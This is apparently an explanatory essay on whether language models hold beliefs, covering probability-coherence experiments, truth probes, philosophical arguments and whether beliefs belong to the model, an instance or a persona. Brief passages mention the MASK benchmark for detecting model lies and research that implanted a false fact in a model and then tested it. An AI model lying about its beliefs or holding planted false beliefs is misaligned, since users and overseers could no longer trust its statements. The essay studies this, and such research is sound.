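Suppose someone asks a model for probabilities about tomorrow's weather. The laws of probability require its answers for the four combinations of rain and cold to add up to 1. "It will rain and be cold" should not be more probable than "it will rain", and sentences that describe the same outcome should get the same probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests these three kinds of law in two ways. Asking each question in a separate chat shows whether one set of credences fits all the model's answers. Asking them all in the same chat is a weaker test, because the model can see its earlier answers and keep to them.

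Smolin and Wilder cite studies from 2024 and 2026 in which models stated probabilities that broke the axioms. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports a related result by Falck and colleagues (2024) about how models learn from a series of observations. A Bayesian learner cannot expect its credence to move in a particular direction, at least when the order of the observations doesn't matter. For example, after two heads in two tosses, the equal-counts program gives a third head a credence of 3/4. A head on the third toss would raise its credence in the next head to 4/5, and a tail would lower it to 3/5. The average of these, weighted by the program's credence in each result, is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as before. Falck and colleagues found that modern language models violated this condition in controlled experiments, some of which used observations like coin tosses.

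Exact coherence is also rare inside the models. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticised the assumptions behind earlier truth probes and built one with more than two classes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this probe to estimate how far a model treats a statement as true, as false or as neither. The estimates rarely satisfied all four of the paper's coherence conditions, for any model or subject. But the test for each condition allowed an error of only one part in a hundred million, which no person would achieve either, so the paper also measures how far the estimates are from coherence.

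Larger models tend to be more consistent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie. This requires first establishing what a model believes, so the test checks whether the model answers related questions consistently. Larger models passed these checks more often. Smolin and Wilder's results for Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5.6 Terra fit this pattern. The poor results for LLaMA 30b's probes date from 2023 and concern the probes at least as much as the model.

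Whether a model's answers are too incoherent to support attributing a belief to it depends on what the attribution is meant to predict. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.8 and dry weather 0.3, which add up to 1.1, we cannot say that its credence in rain is exactly 0.8. But both answers fit the rougher claim that it thinks rain is likely. If it gives each 0.6, its answers do not support even the claim that it thinks rain is more likely than dry weather.

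Incoherence between what a model says and what it decides can also be more or less harmful. Smolin and Wilder consider a model that says an event has a probability of 60 per cent but rejects a bet on it at two to one. On average the bet would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the model seems to contradict itself. If it rejects such bets whenever it states less than 70 per cent and accepts them otherwise, an observer can still predict its choices from its stated probability and that threshold. But if its choices are unrelated to the probabilities it states, the observer has no single credence to ascribe to it. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, likewise hold that a decision maker's beliefs can guide its decisions without forming a valid probability distribution.

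Davidson required a believer to be largely coherent, and people meet this requirement despite well-known errors about probability. The most capable models seem to meet it too in the kinds of decision that Smolin and Wilder studied. Weaker models have at best rough degrees of belief, and their words and bets reflect these on different scales.

### Philosophers on whether the states are beliefs

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), whom Smolin and Wilder quote, define an interpretationist view close to Dennett's. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If this view is right, Smolin and Wilder's figures are direct evidence about whether models have beliefs, though it is unclear from the definition whether an R² of 60 per cent is enough. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free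 will?*, similarly proposes counting an AI system as an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as one.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) defend the claim that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs in the full sense. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that answering requires knowledge, which implies belief. The step from answering to knowledge is the weak one, because a printed timetable gives the answer to a question about trains without knowing anything. The argument therefore needs a reason to say that ChatGPT answers questions as a person does. The experiments on related questions and hostile challenges are better evidence for this than the fact that it replies.

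David Chalmers (2025) says that a system has "quasi-beliefs" if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. The term lets researchers study these states without first deciding whether they are real beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results are enough to support the claim that language models have quasi-beliefs, but Cappelen and Dever also need to show that these states lack nothing that real belief requires.

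Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, yet people keep track of many truths because doing so helped their ancestors survive. A model might likewise keep track of whether New Orleans is in Louisiana because this helps it predict text. The reply is correct, but it shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that models may have no states that meet their standards for belief, in which case ascribing beliefs to models would probably not be very useful.

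Other sceptics doubt that a model's words mean anything to it, because it learned them from text without encountering rain or cakes. Herrmann and Levinstein mention two replies. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things through its connection with the people who wrote the text. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning depends on how a system's internal concepts relate to one another. The first reply would also apply to the theorem prover without sensors. Even if either reply is right, a model still needs a sensor or a report in its context to find out whether it is raining now.

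Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025) point out that, on his view, a machine without experiences could still be a borderline believer if it acted and reasoned in the right ways. Most theories of belief do not require experience, so for most philosophers, whether a machine has beliefs depends on its behaviour and internal organisation, which researchers can test.

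### Which entity believes

When a user asks a model whether it is raining, the believer could be any of at least three things. One is the trained model, which serves many users at once. Another is the instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. The third is a persona, a character that the model adopts in some conversations but not others. Smolin and Wilder mention Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman, and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026) as philosophers who have distinguished such candidates.

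Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs belong only to the trained model or also to individual instances of it, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each domain and had each model reason about every case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times with a request for a probability, which gave 750 answers for each model and domain. If beliefs belonged only to the trained model, answers that followed different pieces of reasoning about a case should vary no more than answers that followed the same piece. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so instances of the same model reached different probabilities for the same case.

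The instances still had a lot in common. Smolin and Wilder could usually predict an instance's answers to some extent from those of another instance that had reasoned separately about the same case, though the first instance's own other answers generally predicted them better. It therefore makes sense to ascribe some beliefs to the model and others to a particular instance. All instances of a model share what it learned in training, so "New Orleans is in Louisiana" can count as a belief of the model. If a user tells one instance "it is raining here", only that instance has the information.

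Personas make it harder to test whether a model's beliefs are coherent. Suppose a user asks a model to play someone who thinks the earth is flat. The character says that ships can fall off the edge, but outside the role the model says that the earth is round. The two answers contradict each other, although the character and the model may each be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) therefore recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing its coherence within that role. This avoids false alarms, but an investigator who is free to attribute every conflicting answer to a different role could make any model look coherent. There should be some independent reason to separate the roles, such as an instruction to play a character.

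Staying consistent within a role also doesn't show that a speaker believes what the character says. An actor can give consistent answers as Hamlet without believing that he is a prince. Sutradhar and Roger wanted their model to treat a false fact like anything else it knew, rather than play the part of a model that believed it. To tell the difference, they checked whether it mentioned the prompt, how it responded to challenges and which words the lens showed. The same tests could show whether a model treats a persona's claims as things it knows or is only playing the persona.

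Language agents are programs that combine a language model with a file of observations, plans and goals written in English. In Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in its file, which makes the agent partly a knowledge base. If its designers replaced the language model and kept the file, the agent would still have its record of who was coming to the party, but its general knowledge of Valentine's Day would come from the new model.
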